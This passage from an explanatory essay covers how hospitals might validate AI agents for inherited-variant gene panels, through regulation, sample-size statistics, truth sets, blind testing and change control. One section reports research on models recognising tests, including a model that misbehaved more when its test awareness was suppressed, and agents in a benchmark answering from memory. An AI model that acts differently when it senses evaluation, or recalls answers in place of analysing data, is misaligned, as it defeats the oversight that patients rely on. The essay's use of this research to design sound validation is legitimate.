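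Determinism is also a limited guarantee. It means that the same file always produces the same output, but no future patient's file will be identical to a validation sample's. A deterministic agent might handle a validation sample correctly and fail on one that differs by three reads. Consistent mistakes can also be hard to spot. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes an AI tool that graded the seriousness of incidents at a drug company. It always rated incidents from one site as medium or low because it had learned from data on a different kind of factory. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it, and the error became visible only when someone compared several months of ratings by site.

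A defender of the argument can reply that variation in chemistry is easier to manage. An assay's errors are usually smooth and bounded, with small errors common and large ones rare. If the legal limit for lead is 200, the laboratory knows that rice at 198 might pass one day and fail the next, and that rice at 100 will pass every time, so it can repeat the measurement whenever a result falls near the limit. An agent may switch to the opposite conclusion, as Claude Opus 5.5 did between "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied", and the laboratory has no scale that shows when a case is close to switching. The model's own probabilities are a poor substitute because, as Drapeau points out, a language model can produce fluent, high-probability text that is entirely wrong.

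This reply is largely right about the statistics, but it does not justify the conclusion. Wet laboratories also have sudden, large errors, such as swapped tubes or contaminated samples, and they handle them by counting how often they occur. A laboratory can count an agent's reversals too. It needs many more runs than it would to estimate a standard deviation, and it has to judge the rate against the harm one reversal could do to a patient.

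Repeating the analysis might also reduce the reversals. If each run gives the wrong one of two labels 10% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is wrong 2.8% of the time. However, runs on the same day may not be independent. For a few prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave five matching labels on one day and a different label on the next, so a vote among the first five would not have revealed the variation.

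The better argument for determinism is that it makes the effects of a change to the system identifiable. Suppose a hospital rewrites one of System B's instructions and finds that ten reports have changed. If the system's outputs vary anyway, the hospital can't tell which of the ten changed because of the new instruction unless it repeats every case many times. If the system is deterministic, the new instruction caused all ten changes. Suzuki adds that an auditor could regenerate an old assessment and see the passages and prompt behind it exactly as the expert did. Saving every output preserves what the system produced, but it can't show that the validated system would still produce it.

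One drawback of a deterministic system is that it hides how close a decision was. The 30 labels that flipped on the H100 must have been near ties, yet the pipeline produced the same labels on every run on the original GPU. A laboratory can recover this information by deliberately varying the configuration, as Suzuki suggests. If it never does, it may mistake a near tie for a confident judgement because the label is always the same.

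### Draft Annex 22 and its exclusion of language models

European medicines regulators came close to writing the stronger view into their rules. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) governs how companies make medicines and how laboratories test each batch before release. In July 2025, European regulators and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, published *Annex 22*, a draft supplement on AI. It covers AI in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, meaning they do not learn while in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. Other models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

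The draft therefore excludes generative AI and large language models from its scope, and states that they should not be put to critical uses either. Companies may use them for other work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable. The draft never mentions agents, as Drapeau notes, but System B would be excluded for three separate reasons: it runs on a language model, can take different paths on two runs, and learns from its cases.

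Suzuki's study seems to weaken the draft's inference that requiring deterministic models rules out language models. A language model on a batch-invariant server with fixed hardware gives identical outputs for identical inputs, which is all that the draft's definition requires, but the draft still excludes it by name. The draft allows the models it accepts to make mistakes, provided they do at least as well as the process they replace on enough test data for adequate statistical confidence. A deterministic model could therefore qualify even if it always made the same mistake on 2% of cases, while a model with the same error rate whose mistakes varied would be banned from critical work. The regulators may have had better reasons for caution, such as hidden training data and changes by suppliers, which Drapeau considers harder problems than varying output, but those reasons would call for different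 rules.

The consultation closed on October 7, 2025, and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes of a February meeting between regulators and industry (EMA, 2026). The agency's inspectors' working group led the drafting. At the February meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical uses within a robust, risk-based framework. GMP Publishing likewise reports that a main theme of the consultation was that the guidance should not ban specific technologies outright.

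EMA responded with a workshop, which its *Good manufacturing practice* page describes as an open session with outside experts on June 30, 2026, and a closed one for the drafting group the next day. EMA first asked the experts how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and how a company would validate an adaptive one. It also asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, meaning controls that prevent or contain a model's errors, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. The last question is more useful than whether a model's output varies, because the answer depends on what happens when the model is wrong.

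The EMA published a report on the workshop on October 2. Suzuki, citing that report, says the drafting group had by then discussed allowing generative models under a risk-based strategy. Regulators elsewhere seem to be moving the same way. The FDA's 2019 definition of a locked algorithm required the same result for the same input, but the 2026 papers on generative AI devices from the FDA and its Japanese counterpart treat reproducibility as one of several properties to evaluate.

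Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on November 4, 2026, according to Bhandari's article. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, gives early 2027 for publication. Until then, the exclusion of language models from critical uses is the only position the regulators have published as draft text, and it is not yet binding.

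## What a test set can show about routine performance

If regulators accept agents whose outputs vary, laboratories will have to show how often those outputs are right. CLIA requires figures for accuracy and precision but does not set the number of samples used to calculate them. Jansen Seheult, who directs digital pathology and AI for blood diseases at the Mayo Clinic, told Albert (2026) that study size and design are "mostly left up to interpretation". A good score can also mislead if the test cases are easier than routine cases, or if the agent or its operators treat a test differently from ordinary work.

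### How many cases without a failure

The calculation that showed how little five identical answers prove also gives the number of test cases a laboratory needs. If an agent gets a proportion *R* of cases right, which engineers call its reliability, it has a chance of *R*ⁿ of getting *n* independent cases all right. Setting this equal to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence that the laboratory wants, gives

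n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 test cases, all answered correctly (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, rounded up). An agent with a reliability below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 59 right.

*Guidelines for Validation of Next-Generation Sequencing–Based Oncology Panels* (Jennings, Arcila and colleagues, 2017), a joint recommendation of the Association for Molecular Pathology and CAP, advises laboratories to test at least 59 samples, the best-known number in sequencing validation. The guidelines were written for panels that look for mutations in tumours, but the same arithmetic applies to inherited variants. Jennings and colleagues also criticise the common practice of testing only 20 samples. A method that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

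At 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. Ruling out a 1% failure rate therefore takes about 300 cases.

The number rises quickly as the target gets stricter. Suppose the hospital tests 2,000 patients a year and 200 of them carry a harmful variant that the panel should find:

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Cases needed, with no failures | Missed variants that would still be possible | Time to collect the cases from the hospital's own patients |
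|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 10 a year | 3.5 months |
| 99% | 299 | 2 a year | 18 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1 every five years | 15 years |

Validation on the usual 59 samples therefore cannot rule out that ten patients a year are falsely reassured, which may surprise people who take "validated" to mean "almost never wrong".

The plan can also reject good agents. An agent with 99% reliability has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59 cases. The laboratory could allow one failure if it tested 93 cases instead, but it has to decide this before it sees any results. If it drops the failed case afterwards, or keeps retesting until the agent passes, it can no longer claim 95% confidence. The same problem arises when a laboratory tests one new version after another.

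### Repeated runs of the same case

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, as Jennings and colleagues point out. A laboratory has good reason to run each case several times, because agents vary from run to run, but repeated runs of the same case are not independent. If System B analyses 59 samples five times each without an error, the laboratory has 295 correct results from only 59 cases, so it cannot claim the 99% reliability that 295 independent cases would suggest.

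It isn't, because runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. A sample with plenty of reads is easy every time. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (r − 1) × ρ.

Here *r* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. ρ is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if the runs of a case always all succeed or all fail. If ρ is 0.5 and an agent is wrong in 10% of runs overall, then after one wrong run, another run of the same case has a 55% chance of being wrong.

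Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. For System B, that is 295 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 98, so the laboratory can claim a reliability of about 97%, not 99%. Running each case more often would barely help, because at this correlation 59 cases can never be equivalent to more than 59 ÷ 0.5 = 118 independent runs.

A perfect score contains no failures from which to estimate the correlation, so the laboratory must take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. In the VariantBench results, GPT-5.6 Sol tried each of the 118 problems three times. Two attempts at the same problem had different outcomes about 12% of the time, whereas two attempts at unrelated problems would differ about 49% of the time. The correlation is therefore about 1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.49, or 0.76, and the 354 attempts gave about as much information as 140 independent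 ones. A hospital's own cases might behave differently, but a correlation of 0.5 doesn't look pessimistic.

### Average accuracy and getting every run right

The headline figure also depends on what is counted. In the same results, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 42% of its attempts, solved 32% of the problems on all three attempts, and solved 50% of them at least once. All three figures are accurate, but a vendor that quotes only the 50% figure is describing what the agent can do when someone already knows which of its answers is right. Nobody in a hospital has that knowledge.

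For a patient whose sample goes through the agent once, average accuracy is the relevant figure. The chance that all *k* runs on a case are right instead measures how the errors are distributed across cases. Suppose two agents are each right in 90% of runs. The first always succeeds on nine cases out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every case. If each case is run five times, the first agent gets all five runs right on 90% of cases, and the second on 0.9⁵, or 59%.

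The erratic agent looks worse but is easier to improve, because a majority vote removes most errors that are independent between runs. Voting does not help the consistent agent, which makes the same errors in every run. A laboratory should therefore report both the average accuracy and the share of cases the agent got right in every run.

Jennings and colleagues also distinguish the average from the individual sample. In their example, 100 samples have a mean depth of 275 reads, with a standard deviation of 50. The laboratory can be 95% confident that the average depth is above 266, but it can rely on only 179 for any single sample, so it learns little about the worst-served patient from a narrow margin around the average.

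### A worked example for System B

Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that System B finds at least 95% of harmful variants. It takes stored DNA samples from 100 patients, each with one harmful variant that another method has confirmed, and runs the agent three times on each sample.

| Runs that found the variant | Patients |
|---|---|
| All three | 96 |
| Two | 2 |
| One | 1 |
| None | 1 |

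1. The agent found the variant in 293 of 300 runs, an average of 97.7%. It found 96% of the variants every time and 99% at least once.
2. Three patients had mixed results, and each contributes two disagreements among its three pairs of runs. That makes six disagreements in 300 pairs, or 2%.
3. If the runs had been independent, about 4.6% of pairs would have disagreed. The correlation is therefore 1 − 2 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.56.
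4. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.56 = 2.12, so the 300 runs are worth about 141 independent ones.
5. The laboratory calculates the lowest accuracy consistent with the results at 95% confidence. With the Wilson method, which works well for rates near 100%, this is 94.5%.

System B narrowly fails. If the laboratory had treated the 300 runs as independent, the lower limit would have been 95.8% and System B would have passed.

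The hospital should also look at which cases went wrong. Suppose 80 of the patients had a single changed letter in their DNA, 20 had a small deletion, and all four problem cases were deletions. The agent then found every single-letter variant in every run, but it did so for only 16 of the 20 deletions (80%). An overall figure of 97.7% would not show this difference between the two types of variant.

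### Truth sets and what they leave out

To count errors, a laboratory needs a truth set, which is a set of samples whose correct answers are known well enough to grade a method against. The standard one for inherited variants is Genome in a Bottle, from a consortium led by NIST, the US measurement institute. *Determining and Validating Germline Variant Confirmation Criteria* (Lincoln, Farwell Hagman and colleagues, 2023) describes seven samples with highly accurate answers for about 90% of the genome. The data also mark the regions where the person is confidently known to have no variant, so a laboratory can count false alarms as well as misses.

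The missing 10% covers regions that the consortium had not fully characterised. These regions include parts of many clinically important genes and tend to have the highest error rates. The samples also come from people without a relevant disease, so nearly all the variants in their protein-coding DNA are single-letter changes. A laboratory that relied on these samples alone would learn very little about deletions, insertions or extra copies of a gene.

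The pipeline guideline already requires separate figures for each type of variant, and these would reveal this gap. Lincoln and colleagues also treat variants in repetitive DNA as a separate class. If a laboratory cannot find 59 samples with a particular type of variant, Jennings and colleagues advise it to back up the sequencing with another validated test, add suitable controls or state the limitation in the report.

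The right number of cases also depends on who takes the test. Lincoln and colleagues give examples for deciding when a laboratory can report a variant without confirming it by a second method. They suggest 300 variants with no false positives for a *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* test on patients with suspected inherited cancer, 15% of whom have a reportable variant. They suggest 900 for screening the general population, where the figure is 1%. True findings are rarer in screening, so the same number of false positives would make up a larger share of the positive reports.

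These studies are affordable because one reference sample contains many variants, and Lincoln and colleagues count variants rather than samples. Counting variants is reasonable for System A, which applies the same rules to each position, but riskier for System B, where one poor choice of threshold can affect every variant in a sample. Suppose the hospital tests 300 variants from five samples, 60 in each. Even if the correlation between variants in the same sample is only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so the 300 variants provide only as much information as about 43 independent ones. Testing an agent therefore requires many different samples, and reference collections have too few.

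### Test conditions for open-ended inputs

Jennings and colleagues recommend choosing samples based on how well a result for one kind of sample, variant or region would apply to another. For System A, the hospital might divide its cases by three types of variant, two kinds of region (ordinary and repetitive) and three levels of DNA quality, giving 18 combinations, or strata. Testing 59 cases in each would take 1,062 cases, which is a large number but not unreasonable for a large laboratory.

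System B's results could also depend on factors that never reach a fixed pipeline. The doctor's letter might suggest a diagnosis, a variant database might be unavailable, the files might arrive in an unfamiliar format, or the agent's memory might contain a misleading note. If each of these four factors has three levels, they form 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Multiplied by the original 18 strata, that makes 1,458 strata, which require 86,022 cases.

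No hospital could do this, so it has to reduce the number of possible conditions. It could replace the doctor's letter with a form that has fixed fields, accept only one file format and stop the analysis if a database is unavailable. Laboratories already work this way with physical samples. Jennings and colleagues say that a laboratory should reject any specimen type it has not validated, and the same rule could apply to a file or a request. The agent loses some flexibility, but inputs that the hospital has decided not to accept can no longer cause unexpected results.

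The hospital could also group cases by the path the agent took, meaning every tool and setting it used. Suppose 300 validation cases produce 40 different paths, 24 of which occur only once. A rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next case will follow a new path by dividing the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of cases. Here that is 24 ÷ 300, or 8%, so about 160 of the hospital's 2,000 patients a year would get an analysis that validation never covered.

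Ordinary software could compare each new path with the list and send unfamiliar ones to a bioinformatician, without having to judge whether the result was right. This check works best for identifying variants, because established tools with identical settings find the same variants whatever the agent's reasons for choosing them. It works less well for the written interpretation, where the agent can follow a familiar path and still draw a new wrong conclusion. A familiar path can also give a wrong result if the agent chose it for the wrong kind of sample.

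### Published answers in training data

Published answers make a truth set useful, but they can also make it unreliable as a test of a language model, which may have learned them in training. AI researchers call this problem leakage or contamination. Some agents in OmicsBench, for example, wrote answers from memory. A variant caller such as the one in System A does not have this problem unless its developers tuned it on the same samples.

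A model probably can't recite the millions of variants in a reference genome, but it might recall the few in well-studied genes, which are the ones a panel covers. An agent with internet access could instead download the published list if it finds the name of a famous cell line in a file. System B could also copy from its own notes if the hospital validates it twice on the same samples without clearing its memory.

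Leakage reduces the evidence in a test by more than the number of leaked cases suggests. Suppose an agent reports 300 reference variants without an error, which would normally show that it is at least 99% reliable. If it recalled 200 of them, only 100 tested its analysis, and the lower limit falls to 97%. The hospital cannot tell which variants the agent recalled, and they may include the difficult ones.

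Cutting off the internet during the test would remove one source of answers, but the test would then use a different configuration from the one that processes patients' samples. Stored samples from the hospital's own past patients avoid both problems. Renaming the files of public samples helps a little, though the DNA still identifies them.

Planted variants can reveal whether an agent is recalling published results instead of analysing the reads. Jennings and colleagues describe software that inserts chosen variants into the sequence files of a well-characterised sample. A hospital could plant ten variants in a public reference sample. An agent that analyses the reads should report them, while one that relies on memory would report the published list without them. This test works even if the planted variants are easier to find than real ones.

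### How laboratories must handle test samples

In proficiency testing, an outside body sends samples with known answers to many laboratories and grades their results. Laboratories know that these samples are tests, so CLIA tries to prevent special treatment. Section 493.801, in the eCFR, requires a laboratory to test the samples along with its regular patient workload, using its routine staff and methods. It must run each one the same number of times as a patient's sample. It must not discuss the samples with other laboratories until the deadline for results has passed. The person who did the work and the laboratory director both sign a statement that the samples were part of the routine workload.

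The rule on the number of runs is especially useful for agents. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a study of veterinary laboratories, describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would analyse a real one only once. System B's operators could similarly run it five times and submit the best report. They could also give it more time to reason, or have an engineer watch over it. None of this requires the agent to recognise the test. The hospital should run System B on each test sample as many times as it plans to for each patient, whether that means a single run or a majority of three.

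Proficiency testing sets a fairly low standard for accuracy. CLIA's pass mark for most tests is 80%, so an agent that was right on only 90% of samples would pass about 92% of five-sample rounds. CLIA does not require an approved proficiency program for gene panels, although laboratories must still check the panels' accuracy another way.

### Announced and blind samples

An attestation can be false, so researchers have compared announced samples with blind ones, which are disguised as ordinary patients' samples. Peterson and Gaensslen (2001) reviewed the results in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, a report to the US Justice Department.

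Lamotte and colleagues published the earliest comparison in 1977, using trials from 1973 and 1975. Laboratories received urine samples containing drugs that were announced as tests, and identical samples that came through hospitals or doctors as if from patients. Wherever the researchers had both results, the laboratories detected a larger share of the drugs in the announced samples.

The best-known study, published by Hansen, Caudill and Boone in *JAMA* in 1985, covered 13 drug-testing laboratories that each received 100 blind samples a year from 1973 to 1981. The laboratories gave fewer correct answers and missed more drugs on these samples than in the announced tests of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). The comparison is imperfect because the announced results covered only 1979 to 1981. The laboratories' blind results did not improve significantly from 1973 to 1981, despite better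 technology.

Later studies, mostly in other fields, found much smaller differences:

| Tests | Announced samples | Blind samples |
|---|---|---|
| CDC urine drug tests, 1973–1980 | 100% correct | 36–60% correct |
| CDC surveys of drug, blood chemistry and lead tests, 1978–1980 | Baseline | 27 percentage points lower |
| Tests for five drugs of abuse, published in 1987 (announced) and 1989 (blind) | 99.2% correct | 97% correct |
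| Army HIV tests, published in 1988 | 100% correct | 99.6% correct |
| HIV tests on 6,967 divided samples, published in 1996 | 11 errors | 16 errors |

Peterson and Gaensslen credit better technology and higher standards for the change. The average can still hide differences between laboratories. In a 1996 study of blood lead tests, six of 22 laboratories scored above 80% on announced samples and below 80% on blind ones. The researchers in the 1989 drug study considered their blind and announced results comparable, but the laboratories missed 2.4% of drugs in the blind round, compared with 0.8% in the announced round.

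Extra care explains only part of the gap. When a doctor didn't request a particular method, some laboratories used a cheaper, less sensitive one that they would not have chosen for a known test sample. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, likewise found more apparent misses when they sent samples blind to 50 commercial laboratories. A hospital could easily create a similar gap by validating System B with the most capable model and then switching to a cheaper one for daily work.

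Blind tests also cover parts of the process that announced tests leave out. A 1979 study of a hospital chemistry laboratory found that measurements on blind and announced samples were comparable, but the blind samples revealed lost reports, clerical errors and misidentified specimens.

### Models that recognise tests

A chemical analyser cannot detect whether a urine sample came from a patient, but a language model may be able to detect whether a task is a test, because it processes the files and instructions and its training data included many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could sort 746 records of AI systems at work into tests (413) and real use (333).

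Li and colleagues measured success by the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with the newest model scoring highest at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 rated almost none of the records from two benchmarks of practical tasks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the work, but rated most of them as tests when asked where the records came from.

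Models' internal activity also differs between test prompts and real ones, even when the models aren't asked to tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used this activity to separate the two kinds of prompt in six models, and it scored above 0.7 for every model.

It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes the evidence. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of being tested and found that safety-related behavior changed, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and saw at most small effects on the answers. More worryingly, *Towards Understanding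 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

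Most of this research is about whether models behave safely, not whether they analyse data correctly. Being watched might lead a model to hide a willingness to break rules, but it gives the model no obvious reason to find more deletions in *BRCA2*. The effects in Knecht and colleagues' study, which is probably the most relevant to a gene panel, are reassuringly small. They don't rule out a difference, because an agent that takes a file for an exercise might check its work more or less thoroughly without any intention to deceive.

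Checking the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found such remarks extremely rare but considers it likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it. A hospital can instead use its own cases to measure whether signs of a test change the agent's performance. It could run the same 100 samples several times with file names and instructions that mention validation, and several times disguised as routine work.

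### Blind samples, fresh cases and shadow running

Blind samples in the routine workflow address special treatment by both people and the model. Some laboratories already use them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a center in Houston studied the way real evidence arrives, then made and submitted imitations in six departments, including toxicology and firearms. In federal workplace drug testing, employers submit control samples as though they came from real donors, according to testimony by HHS, the US health department.

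Cost has prevented wider use of blind tests. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a blind DNA test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as an announced one, because someone has to invent a crime, manufacture the evidence and persuade the police to submit it. In their first ten attempts, one laboratory recognised the test and two cases were never completed.

Blind testing is much cheaper for an agent because its input is a file. The hospital can take a stored file with a confirmed variant, give it a new name and patient number, and put it in the queue. It must keep the report from reaching a doctor or a real patient's record, and delete any notes System B makes about the case so that the agent doesn't learn from a fictitious patient. A blind file does not test how staff handle the blood, so it can't replace blind tubes entirely.

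Blind files are better at revealing a large problem than at proving a small error rate. If the hospital inserts one for every 50 patients, it will insert 40 a year. An agent that missed 5% of variants would have an 87% chance of missing at least one of the 40, compared with 33% for an agent that missed 1%. Whether to keep inserting blind files after release is a question of routine quality control.

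The hospital can solve the problem of leaked answers by using fresh cases, which are recent patients' samples whose results nobody has published and whose variants a second method has confirmed. A system could still recognize that it is being tested, so the hospital should also disguise the cases. A case stops being fresh once a supplier's servers have processed it, because the supplier might use it for training unless the contract forbids this, and System B might have made notes on it.

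Shadow running provides the most realistic test conditions. The agent analyses every new patient's file alongside System A, but doctors receive only System A's results. The samples are real, in their natural proportions, and nothing about them suggests a test. However, nobody knows the right answers. Investigating only the cases on which the two systems disagree misses the errors they share, so it overstates the accuracy of both.

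Suppose that 200 of the year's 2,000 patients carry a harmful variant, and that each system misses ten of them. Six patients are missed by both systems, perhaps because their samples were poor. The systems then disagree on eight patients, and a second method shows which system was right each time. The hospital now knows of 194 patients with a variant, of whom System B found 190, so its sensitivity appears to be 97.9%. The true figure is 95%, but the hospital overestimates it because it cannot distinguish the six patients whom both systems missed from the 1,800 who have no harmful variant.

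For this reason, Jennings and colleagues warn against resolving only the discrepancies. The hospital also has to check some of the cases on which the systems agree. If it picked 300 of the 1,806 negative cases at random and tested them with an independent method, it would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the six. It could improve that chance by checking more of the poor samples, where both systems are most likely to fail together.

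## Locked versions, change control and agents that modify themselves

All of these tests are evidence of how the agent will perform on next year's patients only if the agent has stayed the same or someone has checked what changed. Regulators call software that stays the same "locked", but the word covers two separate properties, and an agent can have one without the other.

### Two conditions in one word

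The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and "does not change with use". Its examples are look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm learns from new cases and then updates, so the same input can produce different outputs before and after the update.

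The agency did not use the definition consistently. The full version is in a footnote, and the main text gives only the first condition. When the FDA announced the paper, it described locked algorithms only as ones that don't continually adapt or learn, which is the second. The difference hardly mattered for the simple classifiers of the time, but it does for agents:

| | Does not change with use | Changes with use |
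|---|---|---|
| Same input and configuration always give the same output | A conventional pipeline, such as System A | An agent on a deterministic server that adds notes to its memory |
| Output can vary | An agent with a fixed model, prompts, tools and memory that picks its words at random | System B, which picks its words at random and also modifies itself |

The first row needs the words "and configuration". Without them, the deterministic agent with a growing memory would fail both conditions, because the same file could produce different reports on Monday and Thursday.

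Only System A is fully locked. A company selling the fixed agent with random sampling could call it locked under the announcement's wording, but a customer could cite the footnote to dispute that. Laboratories should therefore ask vendors which condition they mean by "locked".

The two departures also call for different work. If an agent's output varies but the agent itself doesn't change, the laboratory can measure the variation once and rely on those figures. If a deterministic agent keeps adding notes, the figures go out of date, but the laboratory can update them by running its stored files once after each note. System B has both problems, so it needs repeated runs each time it is retested. Changing with use is the more serious problem, because the laboratory can't measure a version of the agent that doesn't exist yet.

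### Revalidation after a change

Under the pipeline guideline by Roy and colleagues, laboratories lock a pipeline before they validate it. If the validation results show that the pipeline needs a modification, the laboratory has to go back to the tuning stage and validate again.

An agent with its memory switched on could never complete this process. If System B wrote a note after each of 300 validation cases, the laboratory would have to restart validation 300 times. The laboratory could switch the memory off for the study, but the guideline also requires validation to match routine use, so the memory would have to stay off for patient cases too.

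Once a pipeline is released, the guideline requires an appropriate level of revalidation for any change to the code, even a single line. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because the laboratory decides what is appropriate. Roy and colleagues thought it impossible to list every way a pipeline might change, so they leave the extent of revalidation to a qualified professional, whom they expect to understand every change fully. They also require a unique identifier for each modified version. A new sample type, variant type or intended use requires a newly designed validation.

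For System A, the professional might scale the work like this:

| Change | Reasonable revalidation |
|---|---|
| A spelling correction in the report template | Read a few finished reports |
| A new release of a variant database | Rerun stored cases and review every classification that changed |
| A minimum depth of 15 reads instead of 20 | Rerun all stored validation files and look for false variants at positions with 15 to 19 reads |
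| A different variant caller | Repeat the whole software validation on stored files |
| Saliva as well as blood | Design a new validation, from sample collection to report |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing a threshold from 20 to 200 adds one character but could remove nearly every variant. In System A, a bioinformatician can at least trace which steps use the threshold. A new sentence in System B's instructions could affect any decision the agent makes, and nobody can work out all its effects by reading it.

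Rerunning the full set of stored cases is therefore the sensible default when an agent's model or standing instructions change. This needs no new blood samples or sequencing. If one analysis cost $5, running 100 cases three times each would cost $1,500, which is little compared with the cost of the original study. As the number of changes grows, finding cases that the agent's developers have not already used becomes a bigger problem than cost.

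### Predetermined change control plans

A company that sells a medical device generally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrained its model every three months might need four reviews a year. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review future changes together with the original device.

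The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. A change consistent with an authorised plan needs no further submission. The law covers all types of device, and a plan is optional, as agency staff explained in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

The detailed recommendations for AI are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A plan has three parts:

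1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. These may improve measured performance, allow new sources of input or adapt the device to a subgroup of its intended patients. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make each change, and whether the change will apply to every device or only to some sites.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps test data away from the developers. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device and with the most recent version. If a change fails and the fault lies in the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
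3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, its effect on the other changes and the cumulative effect of all of them.

Every planned change must stay within the device's intended use. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, even though the retraining followed the plan.

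The manufacturer also has to follow the protocol exactly. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to determine the right answers by a different standard from the one in its plan, so it needs a new submission. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, and changing the plan usually requires another review.

The part most relevant to agents covers automatic updates, which software makes without a person's decision. The FDA says it will consider plans that include them, even for continuous learning. It notes that they add complexity, suggests limits on what the software may change, and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency early. It does not say what evidence would be enough, so a company with a self-modifying agent would have few settled requirements to rely on when negotiating with the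 agency.

The FDA issued the current edition of the guidance in August 2025 under the same title. It keeps the three parts and the intended-use limit, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by two lawyers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72% included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The researchers called the low use a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that manufacturers have to predict which changes they will want before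 they have seen how the device performs in use, and agents would make this prediction harder.

### Flexible scopes of accreditation

If the hospital builds System B for its own laboratory, it makes no marketing submission and so has no PCCP. The flexible scope used in ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation is another precedent.

A fixed scope lists particular tests, such as lead in rice by a named method. The food laboratory must ask the accreditation body to extend the list before it can offer accredited tests for cadmium in wheat. With a flexible scope, the accreditation body approves a broader field, such as metals in cereals by mass spectrometry, and the laboratory's procedure for developing, validating and authorising methods within it. The laboratory can then add cadmium in wheat without asking first, once it has validated the method. It keeps an up-to-date list of its tests, and assessors later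 examine how it handled some of the additions. A new measurement technique normally falls outside the field and needs a fresh assessment.

Under a PCCP, a manufacturer can make the changes it has listed. Under a flexible scope, a laboratory can decide on changes that nobody has listed, which looks better suited to agents. But the accreditation body grants this freedom because it has examined the staff's competence and their earlier validations, and a named person authorises each new method.

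The precedent fits well if System B proposes a note and a bioinformatician tests it and authorises its use. It does not support letting System B adopt a note by itself, because then nobody has done the work that the accreditation body relied on. An agent that writes a note after every patient could also change 2,000 times a year, while a food laboratory might add five methods.

### A change plan for the gene-panel agent

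Suppose a company sells System B to hospitals and submits this short plan:

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Unchanged: finding small inherited variants in 25 genes, in blood from adults referred by a specialist |
| Modification 1 | Lower the minimum depth for samples from a named clinic, but never below 10 reads. The agent proposes the change and the company approves it, for one hospital at a time |
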